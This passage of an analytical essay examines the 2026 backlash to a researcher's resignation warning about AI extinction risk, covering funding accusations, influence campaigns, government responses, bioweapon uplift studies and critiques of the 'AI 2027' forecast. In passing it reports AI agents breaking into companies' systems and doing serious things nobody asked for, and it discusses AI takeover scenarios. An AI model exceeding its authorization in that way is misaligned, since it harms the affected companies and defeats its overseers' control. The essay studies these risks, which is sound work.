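Dario Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", on September 12 and told CNN the next day that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". Sam Altman and Elon Musk also endorsed finding ways to pace development, according to Johnston. But Amodei's proposal differed from Coxon's. Coxon had written that a solution might need a temporary ban on improving AI models, and that a private company should not decide when to begin the final stage of the race. Amodei's essay ruled out halting training and, as paddo reads it, left Anthropic to choose its own pace while outside evaluators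 watched.

The charge that warnings are a sales pitch applies more to Amodei's proposal than to Coxon's. A company that sets its own pace can keep selling its products, but a ban on better models would hurt its business.

### Objections to the argument and the evidence

Some critics challenged what Coxon had written. Forlini (2026), a reporter at Fortune, complained that Coxon had not answered the most important question of what anyone should do about the danger. The complaint is reasonable because the message frightened so many people, although Coxon did mention a temporary ban. But it does not refute the warning, since people can identify a danger before they know how to prevent it.

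In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, first published by the British protest group Pull The Plug, Jones (2026) objected that Coxon's posts gave little detail about how AI would wipe out humanity. Marcus made the same objection at greater length. It is the best criticism of the thread, which described what AI developers believed without explaining why they were right.

Jones went further and wrote that there was no evidence for Coxon's claim, or for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. This is too strong. In his essay, Amodei named recursive self-improvement as a concern "including at Anthropic", and the summer's break-ins showed that AI agents could do serious things nobody had asked them to do. Neither fact shows that extinction is likely. Jones also wrote that rogue AI could build bioweapons or attack critical infrastructure, and called those risks serious. He and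 Coxon disagree mainly about how bad the worst outcome could be and how likely it is, which is a smaller disagreement than "no evidence" implies.

Other critics were angry with Anthropic. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport found Hubinger's reply more shocking than the resignation. Readers can share that reaction without deciding whether Hubinger's estimate is right, because a company whose senior staff believe such an estimate has to explain why it continues.

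The thread's huge audience is little evidence of whether Coxon was right. Lichtenberg cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an "availability cascade", in which a belief seems more plausible simply because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a warning just as easily whether it is true or false, and can also spread the claim that the warning was a hoax.

### Who helped, and who paid

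The resignation was partly a planned media event. The Wall Street Journal published its interview with Coxon 18 minutes before his thread appeared, and three AI policy accounts shared the thread within 15 minutes. paddo concludes that there was a press embargo, in which a journalist gets a story early and agrees to hold it until a set time. People who resign with a public message often arrange one, and it doesn't make the message insincere.

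*Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026) describes posts by the researcher Parker Thayer, who called the thread the start of a "VERY sophisticated and well-funded PR operation" to help Democrats regulate AI. Thayer found that the people who first shared it belonged to networks funded by the same people as the AI companies. These donors included Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, who helped create Skype, both of whom had invested in Anthropic. Thayer also found it suspicious that the thread appeared so close to the release of Senator Bernie Sanders's bill on superintelligence.

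Thayer's evidence supports the claim that people who already worried about extinction helped spread the thread, but it is much weaker on why they did so. Sanders was already drafting a bill to pause AI, as paddo points out, so the dates could be close without Coxon being part of a plan. The theory also conflicts with the financial interests of the investors it implicates. A pause on advanced research would probably make Anthropic's shares less valuable, so Moskovitz and Tallinn would lose money if the supposed operation succeeded.

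Musk replied to Thayer that the groundwork for "this psy op" had been prepared for a long time. But he also endorsed pacing, so he evidently did not think a suspicious publicity campaign made its cause wrong. He owns a rival AI company, which gives him a motive to attack Anthropic and perhaps also a motive to want everyone to slow down together.

On September 24, the news outlet Pirate Wires made a more specific allegation. It reported that DEY., a public relations firm that represents prominent people in AI safety, had booked Coxon's interviews, although he had insisted that he wasn't working with any outside organization. *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar* (SmokingJoe, 2026), a post copied to a conservative forum, gives the main claims. One unnamed source said that DEY. had also booked Nate Soares in advance for interviews that coincided with Coxon's announcement.

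If the sources are right, Coxon's denial was false or relied on a very narrow meaning of "working with". Readers would then have good reason to trust him less where they have only his word, such as on what executives say in private. The denial would matter less for the claim that many AI researchers fear extinction, because Hubinger and others confirmed that claim under their own names. Unnamed sources can't settle the matter, but the allegation is specific enough that emails or invoices could confirm or refute it.

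The broadest attack on funding came from Bass (2026), who published what he called an audit of Anthropic's finances on September 14. His argument was roughly this:

1. Moskovitz put Anthropic stock into the Good Ventures Foundation, where its value rose from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion in about 16 months.
2. That stock is now most of the foundation's portfolio, and the foundation is the main source of money for a network of AI safety groups.
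3. The network includes METR, which Amodei had proposed as an independent evaluator of Anthropic's models, and the Tarbell Center, which supports journalism about AI.
4. Therefore, METR and the Tarbell Center need Anthropic to succeed, and nobody can trust them to judge it independently.

Bass concluded that METR was "on Anthropic's payroll". That doesn't follow even if all his figures are right, because a foundation that owns shares in a company is not the company. But an evaluator whose funding depends on the value of Anthropic's shares does have a conflict of interest, and should disclose it before anyone relies on its judgment.

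It is less clear that the conflict would lead anyone to warn of extinction. A group that wanted to protect the shares would have more reason to play down a model's dangers than to support a ban. Bass answers that warnings create hype and lead to rules that favor Anthropic. This is the regulatory capture argument again, and it needs the same evidence about particular rules.

In late October, Wang (2026) alleged in the Stanford Review article *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* that effective altruists had made a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown. The article describes a network of political action committees, charities, research groups and advocates. But people who want a law usually plan a campaign for it, so planning alone is not a sign of deceit.

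### Coxon's career and character

Several attacks depended on how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic. Tenbarge's *I don't believe AI will kill us all* (2026) put it at "about six weeks (or at most a few months)" and linked to a post by the technology critic Ed Zitron. Coxon said it was four months, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). Employees had to stay for six months before they owned their shares, so by his account he left two months too early to keep any.

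The published dates conflict. paddo accepts that Coxon was there for four months but also repeats a report that he joined in July, which would mean ten weeks at most. The four-month figure is the only one that comes from Coxon himself, and it agrees with what he said about his shares, though an offer letter would settle the question.

Coxon's opening post said that he had spent three years doing research "at both OpenAI and Anthropic". That was the combined total, and most of it was at OpenAI. By every published figure he was new to Anthropic, so he is a weaker witness to its private conversations than a longtime employee would be. His colleagues' replies largely made up for this weakness.

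The shares are relevant to the charge that he was advertising. Coxon told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owned shares in OpenAI, which gave him some financial interest in the industry's success, but accusing OpenAI of gambling with everyone's lives would be unlikely to serve that interest.

In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026), an AI developer himself, attacked the popular story that Coxon was a programmer who looked at his own work and became alarmed. Goertzel wrote that Coxon had been a fellow at a London "college of political technology" in 2021 and had received $20,159 in 2022 from a Good Ventures scholarship program for people interested in the long-term future. He admitted that the exact sum was "online gossip", since the records no longer seemed to be public.

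If Coxon feared AI before he joined OpenAI, his resignation is weaker evidence that working inside an AI company changes people's minds, and it is fair to point that out. But most of his thread reported what his colleagues thought, and his earlier beliefs don't make that report false. Goertzel also conceded that Coxon's fear seemed heartfelt and that his technical skills were real, and he described a plan to change AI companies from within as "not a stupid idea". Goertzel promised a media conspiracy in his headline, but his evidence supports only the claim that a committed activist chose a good moment to speak.

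Marcus rejected a forecast without joining an attack on the person who made it. He dismissed predictions of extinction by 2030 but complained that people, apparently on the right, were trying to "assassinate Coxon's character". Someone had called Coxon an entry-level employee, which Marcus thought absurd because Coxon had spent more than two years on a technical team at OpenAI. Marcus suspected that false claims about Coxon's time at Anthropic came from an inaccurate AI-written profile.

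Marcus could do this because he judged each of Coxon's claims separately. He treated Hubinger's reply as corroboration of what people at the two companies believed, and he agreed that the companies were guilty of hubris. He rejected only the use of those beliefs to predict what would happen in the world. He was not gentle, and called Coxon a "card-carrying member" of the "Doomer" party, but readers could learn from his post which parts of the warning to take seriously.

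### Johnston's analysis of the backlash

In an analysis that Model Republic published on September 25, Johnston tried to find out who was behind the attacks. He has a side in the dispute because he founded the Midas Project, a watchdog group that presses AI companies to take safety more seriously. Model Republic's website links to that group's social media accounts.

He used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts from X and identify dozens of accounts promoting the backlash. He then sorted their posts into nine lines of attack, including calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", connecting AI safety to the "woke left", criticizing METR, and arguing that existing liability laws make new regulation unnecessary. All nine had been around for some time but became much more common right after the resignation and Amodei's essay.

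Johnston concluded that overlapping groups with ties to the AI industry and the White House had written or spread much of this material. Among them were:

- Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action, two political groups with ties to the industry;
- Alliance for the Future, which opposes regulation and does not disclose its donors;
- the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which funds some of this political work;
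- the *All-In* podcast, which has ties to the White House and to Innovation Council Action.

The analysis is good evidence that people with money or power at stake took a large part in the backlash. It can't show what share of all the critics they were, because Johnston looked for accounts that promoted the attacks, and such a search tends to find the busiest ones. Suppose 1,000 accounts attack Coxon. The 60 with industry ties post 50 times each, and the other 940 post four times each. A researcher who studies the 80 busiest accounts will find all 60 with ties. They will make up three quarters of the sample, although they were only 6 percent of the critics and wrote less than half the posts (3,000 of 6,760).

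A sudden rise in attacks also doesn't show that anyone coordinated them, because everyone was reacting to the same news. Amodei had just proposed outside evaluators, so METR was an obvious target for people who disliked the proposal, whether or not they had spoken to each other. Coxon's defenders must also have posted much more that week. To establish coordination, a researcher would need evidence of payments, shared instructions or identical wording from accounts that claimed to be independent.

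Thayer and Johnston made much the same inference from opposite sides. Each found people with overlapping connections who said similar things at about the same time, and suspected a campaign. Anyone convinced by one argument should find the other about as convincing. Johnston comes close to admitting this when he writes that the accusation "fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets".

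In November, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* reported that, over more than a year, more than 80 influencers on X had probably been paid to promote articles favorable to the AI industry, some of which attacked "AI doomers". Most of the posts gave no sign of payment, but one was labeled an ad and named Build American AI, a group connected to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. This makes a paid campaign against x-risk advocates more believable, but it doesn't show that anyone paid for the attacks on Coxon. The report also comes from the same publisher as Johnston's analysis.

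The connection to Brockman also complicates the theory that AI companies planned the extinction warnings. OpenAI's chief scientist was calling for extreme caution while a group connected to Brockman, the company's president, was apparently paying for favorable publicity.

Some of Johnston's criticisms would affect present-day harms more than others. Someone who believes that effective altruism is a cult may still want rules for chatbots. But the argument that liability laws are enough applies as much to biased hiring software and denied insurance claims as to superintelligence. If legislators accept it, people with ordinary complaints about AI will have to rely on lawsuits after the damage has happened.

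### Critics with no industry ties

Many critics had no known connection to the industry. Johnston himself names several, including the commentators Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams, and Jim Stewartson on the left, who dismisses safety fears as industry hype. Financial ties to the industry therefore explain only part of the backlash.

Tenbarge and Jones wrote because they cared about other harms. Tenbarge, a journalist, had shared a skeptical discussion of Coxon's thread, and many anxious readers messaged her because they couldn't see why an industry would say such things about itself. She answered that apocalyptic claims build hype and influence regulation while the public suffers from AI pollution, disinformation and fake nude images, and she linked to reporting on each. Jones listed copyright theft, bias and environmental damage, and complained that companies keep their training data secret.

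Readers who came to read about existential risk thus learned about harms that Coxon hadn't mentioned, which is the clearest way attacks on him could have helped discussion of present-day harms. But Tenbarge dismissed such warnings as resting on "literally nothing" a few weeks after AI agents had broken into real companies' systems, and she repeated the doubtful figure of six weeks. A reader who noticed either mistake might have trusted her less about pollution.

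Jones blames the warnings for the public's confusion. He writes that when someone announces a new catastrophe, he can't tell whether it is real or "whether an IPO lurks around the corner". Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public. But he proposes more openness about how AI models work and what goes into them, which would help existential-risk advocates at least as much as him.

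### How governments responded

Politicians reacted to the thread immediately. Within about two days, Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican who had led the attempt to block state AI laws, called the risk "scary as hell". In Britain, a former Treasury minister wanted an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed a ban on "out-of-control" AI development, according to Lichtenberg. Dozens of members of Congress called for action. Ough notes that most of them were Democrats, which made it easier for opponents to present the subject as partisan.

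The public noticed too. Johnston cites polling by Blue Rose Research in which the salience of AI, or how much it was on people's minds, rose more in one week than in the previous year. The result doesn't show which dangers people had in mind. Someone who started thinking about AI because of Coxon may have gone on to worry about extinction, their job or their electricity bill. The poll therefore fits both the idea that worries about AI reinforce each other and the idea that concern about extinction took attention from everything else.

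The most ambitious proposal was Sanders and Casar's bill to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced research. It would do nothing directly about software that already makes biased decisions. But a pause would probably reduce demand for new data centers, so the bill offered something to people who cared about pollution and power prices but not extinction.

Johnston reports that by September 25, President Trump had posted that fears of AI "taking over the World" were "a HOAX", and that the White House had shared a Pentagon account's call for "Americanism, not effective altruism". Attacks on x-risk advocates were now coming from the top of the government, and they suggested that anyone worried about AI was on the wrong political side.

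Yet on September 29 Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The law firm Arnold & Porter explained in November that the administration had begun using "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, so the title does not limit the accord to systems smarter than humans. According to Reuters, the White House said on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls were due by January 31, 2027.

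The president's talk of a hoax did not prevent an agreement on safety. It may have helped keep the agreement voluntary, but the administration had opposed binding rules long before Coxon resigned. The accord also gives the criticism of METR's funding some practical importance. If a foundation's Anthropic shares could bias an evaluator, a direct payment from the company under audit could do so more easily. Critics who objected to METR's funding in September therefore had good reason to object to direct payments in December.

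### Data centers, schools, chatbots and jobs

If extinction talk or the attacks on Coxon pushed ordinary harms aside, officials should have done less about those harms after September 8. The public had turned against data centers well before then. Lichtenberg reports that three trackers found opinion moving from an even three-way split to majority opposition in February and March 2026. By September, 64 percent of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey said building data centers rapidly was not a good thing, and 77 percent worried about higher electricity rates. Local opposition had blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of the year. Over the summer, the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, a Republican and a Democrat who had both welcomed the industry, moved to pause or restrict construction.

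Lichtenberg thinks this anger helps to explain why Coxon's warning spread when earlier ones had not. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023, when data centers weren't yet a political issue, and Leike left OpenAI in 2024, when organized opposition barely existed. If Lichtenberg is right, a present-day harm made people more receptive to a warning about extinction, which is nearly the opposite of the distraction hypothesis. The explanation is plausible, but only a handful of resignations support it, and the summer's break-ins and the replies from Coxon's colleagues may also have helped his warning spread.

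If the number of blocked or delayed projects fell well below the baseline of 75 after September, while companies kept proposing as many as before, that would suggest the fight over extinction had drawn effort away from local campaigns.

While the argument about extinction continued that September, Education Week reported that the country's two largest school districts, New York City and Los Angeles, had announced bans on student use of generative AI. New York's ban covered elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles declared a moratorium for all students. Decisions of that size take time to prepare, so Coxon's thread probably had little to do with them.

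State officials also kept up pressure on chatbot companies. Character.AI, a companion service that had faced lawsuits over the deaths of minors who used it, announced bankruptcy in October. In November, 42 state attorneys general objected to a sale of its users' conversations, according to TechSpot. Their objection concerned a harm unrelated to superintelligence, and it came two months after the biggest news story yet about AI extinction risk.

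The news on jobs was more about evidence than action. In November, Axios described a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would have predicted. The report attributed the shortfall to a lack of hiring rather than layoffs and named AI as a possible cause. It showed that work on the subject had continued, but the findings would protect jobs only if employers or legislatures acted on them.

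## The critics' record as a check

Many critics of x-risk advocates see themselves as a check on exaggeration, so their record can be judged by what they have corrected. A criticism is a useful check if it addresses a specific claim, can be tested against evidence, and changes what someone believes or does. Seymour's remark that AI risk is a "PR game" fails this test because it doesn't identify which warning is wrong. Two other criticisms, one about biological weapons and one about a forecast, meet all three conditions.

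### What AI adds to the biological threat

By 2023, some researchers were warning that AI could help amateurs make dangerous viruses. One study showed that a language model could give accurate information about pathogens capable of causing a pandemic. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues pointed out that such information was already on the internet. They argued that researchers should measure marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds beyond that of search engines and other existing tools.

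Their paper is about open models, which anyone can download and modify, and which a developer can't take back after releasing them. They asked anyone who warns about the misuse of such a model to do six things:

- identify who would misuse it and how;
- estimate the existing risk without open models;
- describe the existing defenses;
- give evidence that open models add to the risk;
- consider how easily new defenses could deal with the added risk;
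- state the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues applied this list to seven studies of different kinds of misuse and found six of them incomplete. The biological study, for example, gave no evidence that open models increased the danger. They added that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong. Some of these critics worked for companies that release or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face, but readers could check the criticism without trusting them. Within three months, *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on open AI, had summarized all six steps on the list.

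Two years later, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) supplied the missing comparison in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, though the criticism may not have prompted them. They gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to attempt tasks that model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet but not AI. The rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that screen for dangerous requests.

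| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Finished the three core tasks | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |
| What the researchers had assumed | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| What experts and skilled forecasters predicted | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, one of the core tasks | 55.3% | 68.8% |

The difference on the core tasks was not statistically significant, and the difference in growing cells narrowly missed the usual threshold. Experts had expected AI to more than double the success rate, so the trial gave them reason to change their minds. Participants in both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials.

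But only nine people finished the core tasks, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues later pooled results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the data were still compatible with no benefit. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the trial as an estimate of the worst case, since newer models or more skillful users might do better.

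Stronger models have since appeared. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached the company's lower risk threshold, which concerns known types of chemical and biological weapons. In November, Anthropic judged that the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, which concerns novel ones. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability in advance. Anthropic was assessing its own products in both cases, and finding out how much today's models help a novice would take a new trial.

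Kapoor and colleagues were therefore right that the early warnings lacked evidence. Citing the 2025 trial today to show that AI adds nothing to the biological threat would repeat the mistake they criticized, because the study can't support that conclusion. Their paper also has little bearing on extinction caused by AI itself, because it leaves out AI takeover scenarios.

The same method made one warning about a present-day harm more convincing. Kapoor and colleagues found that open image models considerably increased the risk of fake sexual images made without the subject's consent. People had long made such images with Photoshop, but an open model adapted to depict a particular person made them much easier to produce without special skill. Many of these models could run on a phone or laptop, and users could easily get around the safeguards. Kapoor and colleagues thought it was too late to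 stop the spread of the general models, but called for a crackdown on versions tailored to this purpose. Campaigners could use that analysis to answer anyone who said AI had changed nothing.

### The model behind "AI 2027"

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) is a month-by-month story in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. In one of its two endings, AI kills everyone. Almost a million people visited the website within weeks. The story came with a statistical model that estimated when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that could do any programming task as well as the best engineer at a leading AI company, but much faster and more cheaply.

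One version of the model relied on time horizons. An AI's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, here 80 percent, measured by how long they take people. The forecasters started from a horizon of 15 minutes and assumed it would double in about four and a half months. They gave substantial weight to a scenario in which each doubling took 10 percent less time than the one before.

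A physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique in June 2025 and worked out what that assumption implied. The doublings take 4.5 months, then 4.05, then about 3.65, and so on. The total time for infinitely many of them is:

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

On this curve, the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whether it starts at 15 minutes or 15 nanoseconds. This shows that the choice of curve largely determined the date, though the forecasters had given only brief arguments for that choice. The result doesn't make their model absurd, because they stopped following the curve before it reached infinity.

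titotal also ran the model backwards, and found that it implied a much larger acceleration of AI research since 2022 than one of the forecasters believed had happened. A graph that the team had shared widely turned out not to come from the model at all. The critic made mistakes too, and withdrew an accusation that the forecasters had left a parameter out of their write-up.

The forecasters had offered to pay for good criticism. In *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, they report that they gave $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson. Fixing one bug that titotal found would have delayed the median date for a superhuman coder by nine months. After that fix, the other corrections and a few small improvements of the forecasters' own, the median moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell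 from about 55 percent to about 30 percent.

They did not concede every point. They now think they should have given the accelerating curve more weight, because an AI that could do every task people can do would have an infinite time horizon by this measure, and a horizon that doubles at a steady rate never becomes infinite. They also rejected titotal's advice not to base life decisions on such a weak model. They argue that someone deciding whether to go to law school has to assume something about the future of AI, and that a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. That is reasonable if people know how flawed the model is, but many of those who saw the graph online probably didn't.

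Since then, the forecasters have revised their dates in both directions:

| When | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Median of August 2027 |
| After the corrections | Superhuman coder | Median of November 2029 |
| Early 2026 | AI that a company would keep even if it had to lay off all its human programmers | Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
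| November 2026 | AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers | Probably in 2027 |

In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable predictions had been about 65 percent as fast as in *AI 2027*. They raised that figure to 75 percent in July. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's date for full automation of programming earlier. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that relying on time horizons had "huge weaknesses". One was that the answer depended heavily on how far the trend would accelerate, which had been titotal's main complaint. They added methods based on how much AI speeds up programmers and on AI companies' revenue.

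The largest revision followed a report by METR, the evaluator whose funding Bass had attacked. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that this put AI's contribution five months ahead of the "AI 2027" story. Even their most aggressive August forecast had given less than a 4 percent chance of so much acceleration by November. They now expect an AI to surpass human researchers in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down.

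In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) largely endorses METR's findings but argues that they concern only the automation of AI research. An AI that excels at improving AI may still need data from other fields, such as medicine or law, before it can surpass experts there, and METR did not study how quickly it could get that data.

titotal was right about the model, yet the original date is plausible again. Finding errors in an argument for 2027 removed a reason to believe in that date without showing that a later one was correct. The critique still improved the debate, because the forecasters fixed the errors and looked for better evidence.

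titotal could find those errors because the forecasters had published their code. Outsiders can't check METR's conclusions in the same way. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it wanted to avoid helping other developers. A critic who wants to test the estimate would learn more from that evidence than from a list of METR's donors.

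### What skeptics said AI couldn't do

Skeptics' predictions about AI's abilities have a worse record. Bender, Gebru and their coauthors called language models "stochastic parrots" in 2021, and in 2025 Bender and Hanna still described AI as elaborate autocomplete. In his December 2024 exchange with Newton, Marcus expected progress in language models to slow.

Retraction Watch reported that in October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. On the same day, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about the limits of efficient computation, in a form that the proof checker Lean could verify. According to Scott Aaronson's "The Mathocalypse", the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof's construction was completely new. A proof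 of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with AI, followed in November.

AI has also become much better at programming. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes AI systems that often complete enormous software projects if the result is easy to check. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic" acceleration. To meet that threshold, progress must be twice as fast as the fastest rate the company sustained before AI contributed much, and AI must plausibly be the cause. Cotra works at METR but did not work on its report.

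"Autocomplete" still partly describes how developers train language models, which first learn to predict the next word. But it was a bad guide to what the models would be able to do. Marcus was also wrong about the slowdown, although he had admitted that he might be.

One original proof is enough to refute the claim that AI can only imitate, so the remaining failures are poor evidence for it. OpenAI withdrew three of its manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, and Mowshowitz notes that the model had received about 4,000 problems, so it made reported progress on fewer than one in ten. These failures are still good reasons to check what AI produces.

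Skeptics can make their claims easier to test by attaching dates to them, as *My AI Predictions for 2027* does. Its author thought the "AI 2027" timeline was far too fast and predicted that by the end of 2027 AI would be "still not meaningfully self-improving" and nothing "particularly scary" would have happened. The hacks of summer 2026 have probably refuted the second prediction. METR's findings make the first look doubtful, although "meaningfully" leaves room for argument. A third prediction, that AI would not have fully automated AI research, could still come true.

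X-risk advocates should face the same test. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. If this hasn't happened by late 2027, that won't show he was wrong, because a risk can be real even if the event never happens. Critics should therefore ask him now how likely he thinks a takeover is, and what he expects to see first if he is right.

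### What they said about harm

The same skeptics' claims about present-day harms have held up much better, because most of those claims never depended on AI being weak. The exploitation of workers that Gebru and colleagues criticized in 2023 is no less harmful if AI can prove theorems. Fake sexual images hurt people whether or not the model that made them understands anything, and more capable systems could worsen the flood of synthetic media.

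Warnings about unreliability have also held up in many settings. The models that gave the novices wrong DNA sequences were among the best available in mid-2025, and the chatbot that made up a ship's nuclear cargo shows how dangerous a confident mistake can be. Nothing AI achieved in 2026 contradicts Marcus's general point that people trust these systems too much.

Claims about jobs do depend on what AI can do. A union that believes AI can't do its members' work may advise those who are laid off to wait for the employer to discover its mistake and rehire them. If the AI can do the work, they will have lost months in which they could have bargained for retraining or a share of the savings, even though the union was right to worry about them.

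This is how a skeptic's errors can hurt the people the skeptic wants to protect. It is also a reason to judge each claim separately. Bender's record on what language models can do should make readers more cautious about her next prediction on that subject, but it is weak evidence about whether a company exploits its workers.

### Evidence, character and present-day harms

Kapoor and colleagues, like titotal, succeeded by criticizing evidence, without having to show that the people they criticized were insincere or had suspicious donors. titotal called the forecasters' work "shoddy toy models", but let one of them check the critique for errors before publication and shared the code behind its graphs. *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* praises both steps. By comparison, the disputes over how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic did not improve anyone's estimate of the danger.

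Scrutiny of money and motives might still lead a company to disclose a payment or let an outsider see its data. But an accusation of bias is at most a reason to suspect that a number is wrong, and someone then has to find the mistake.

Only the work on marginal risk clearly helped people concerned with present-day harms, by strengthening the case against fake sexual images. titotal's critique did nothing directly for someone denied a loan by an algorithm. It could have some value for workers, who can plan better with an accurate forecast of when AI will replace programmers, but it doesn't seem to have been written for them, and there is no sign that unions or legislators used it.

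Both cases are also unusually favorable to critics. People remember them because the criticism was good and produced a visible result. Davies claimed in *ai 2027 misrepresents scientific reports* that reports cited in the same forecast did not support its predictions. Anyone can check this specific claim by reading the reports, but it attracted only a handful of comments, one of which pointed readers to titotal's critique instead. Many other criticisms of evidence have probably been ignored, and some must have been wrong.

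Kapoor and titotal also criticized published work that was detailed enough to check, and the "AI 2027" team had invited criticism. A vague warning on social media gives critics much less to correct, and its author may never reply. Counting famous successes therefore exaggerates how often critics improve the debate.

The "AI 2027" bounty program could provide a fairer sample if its organizers published every submission, including those they rejected. Researchers who didn't know which submissions had won money could sort them into criticisms of evidence, arguments and motives, then count how many of each kind had changed the forecast. The sample would still leave out critics who distrusted the forecasters too much to submit anything.
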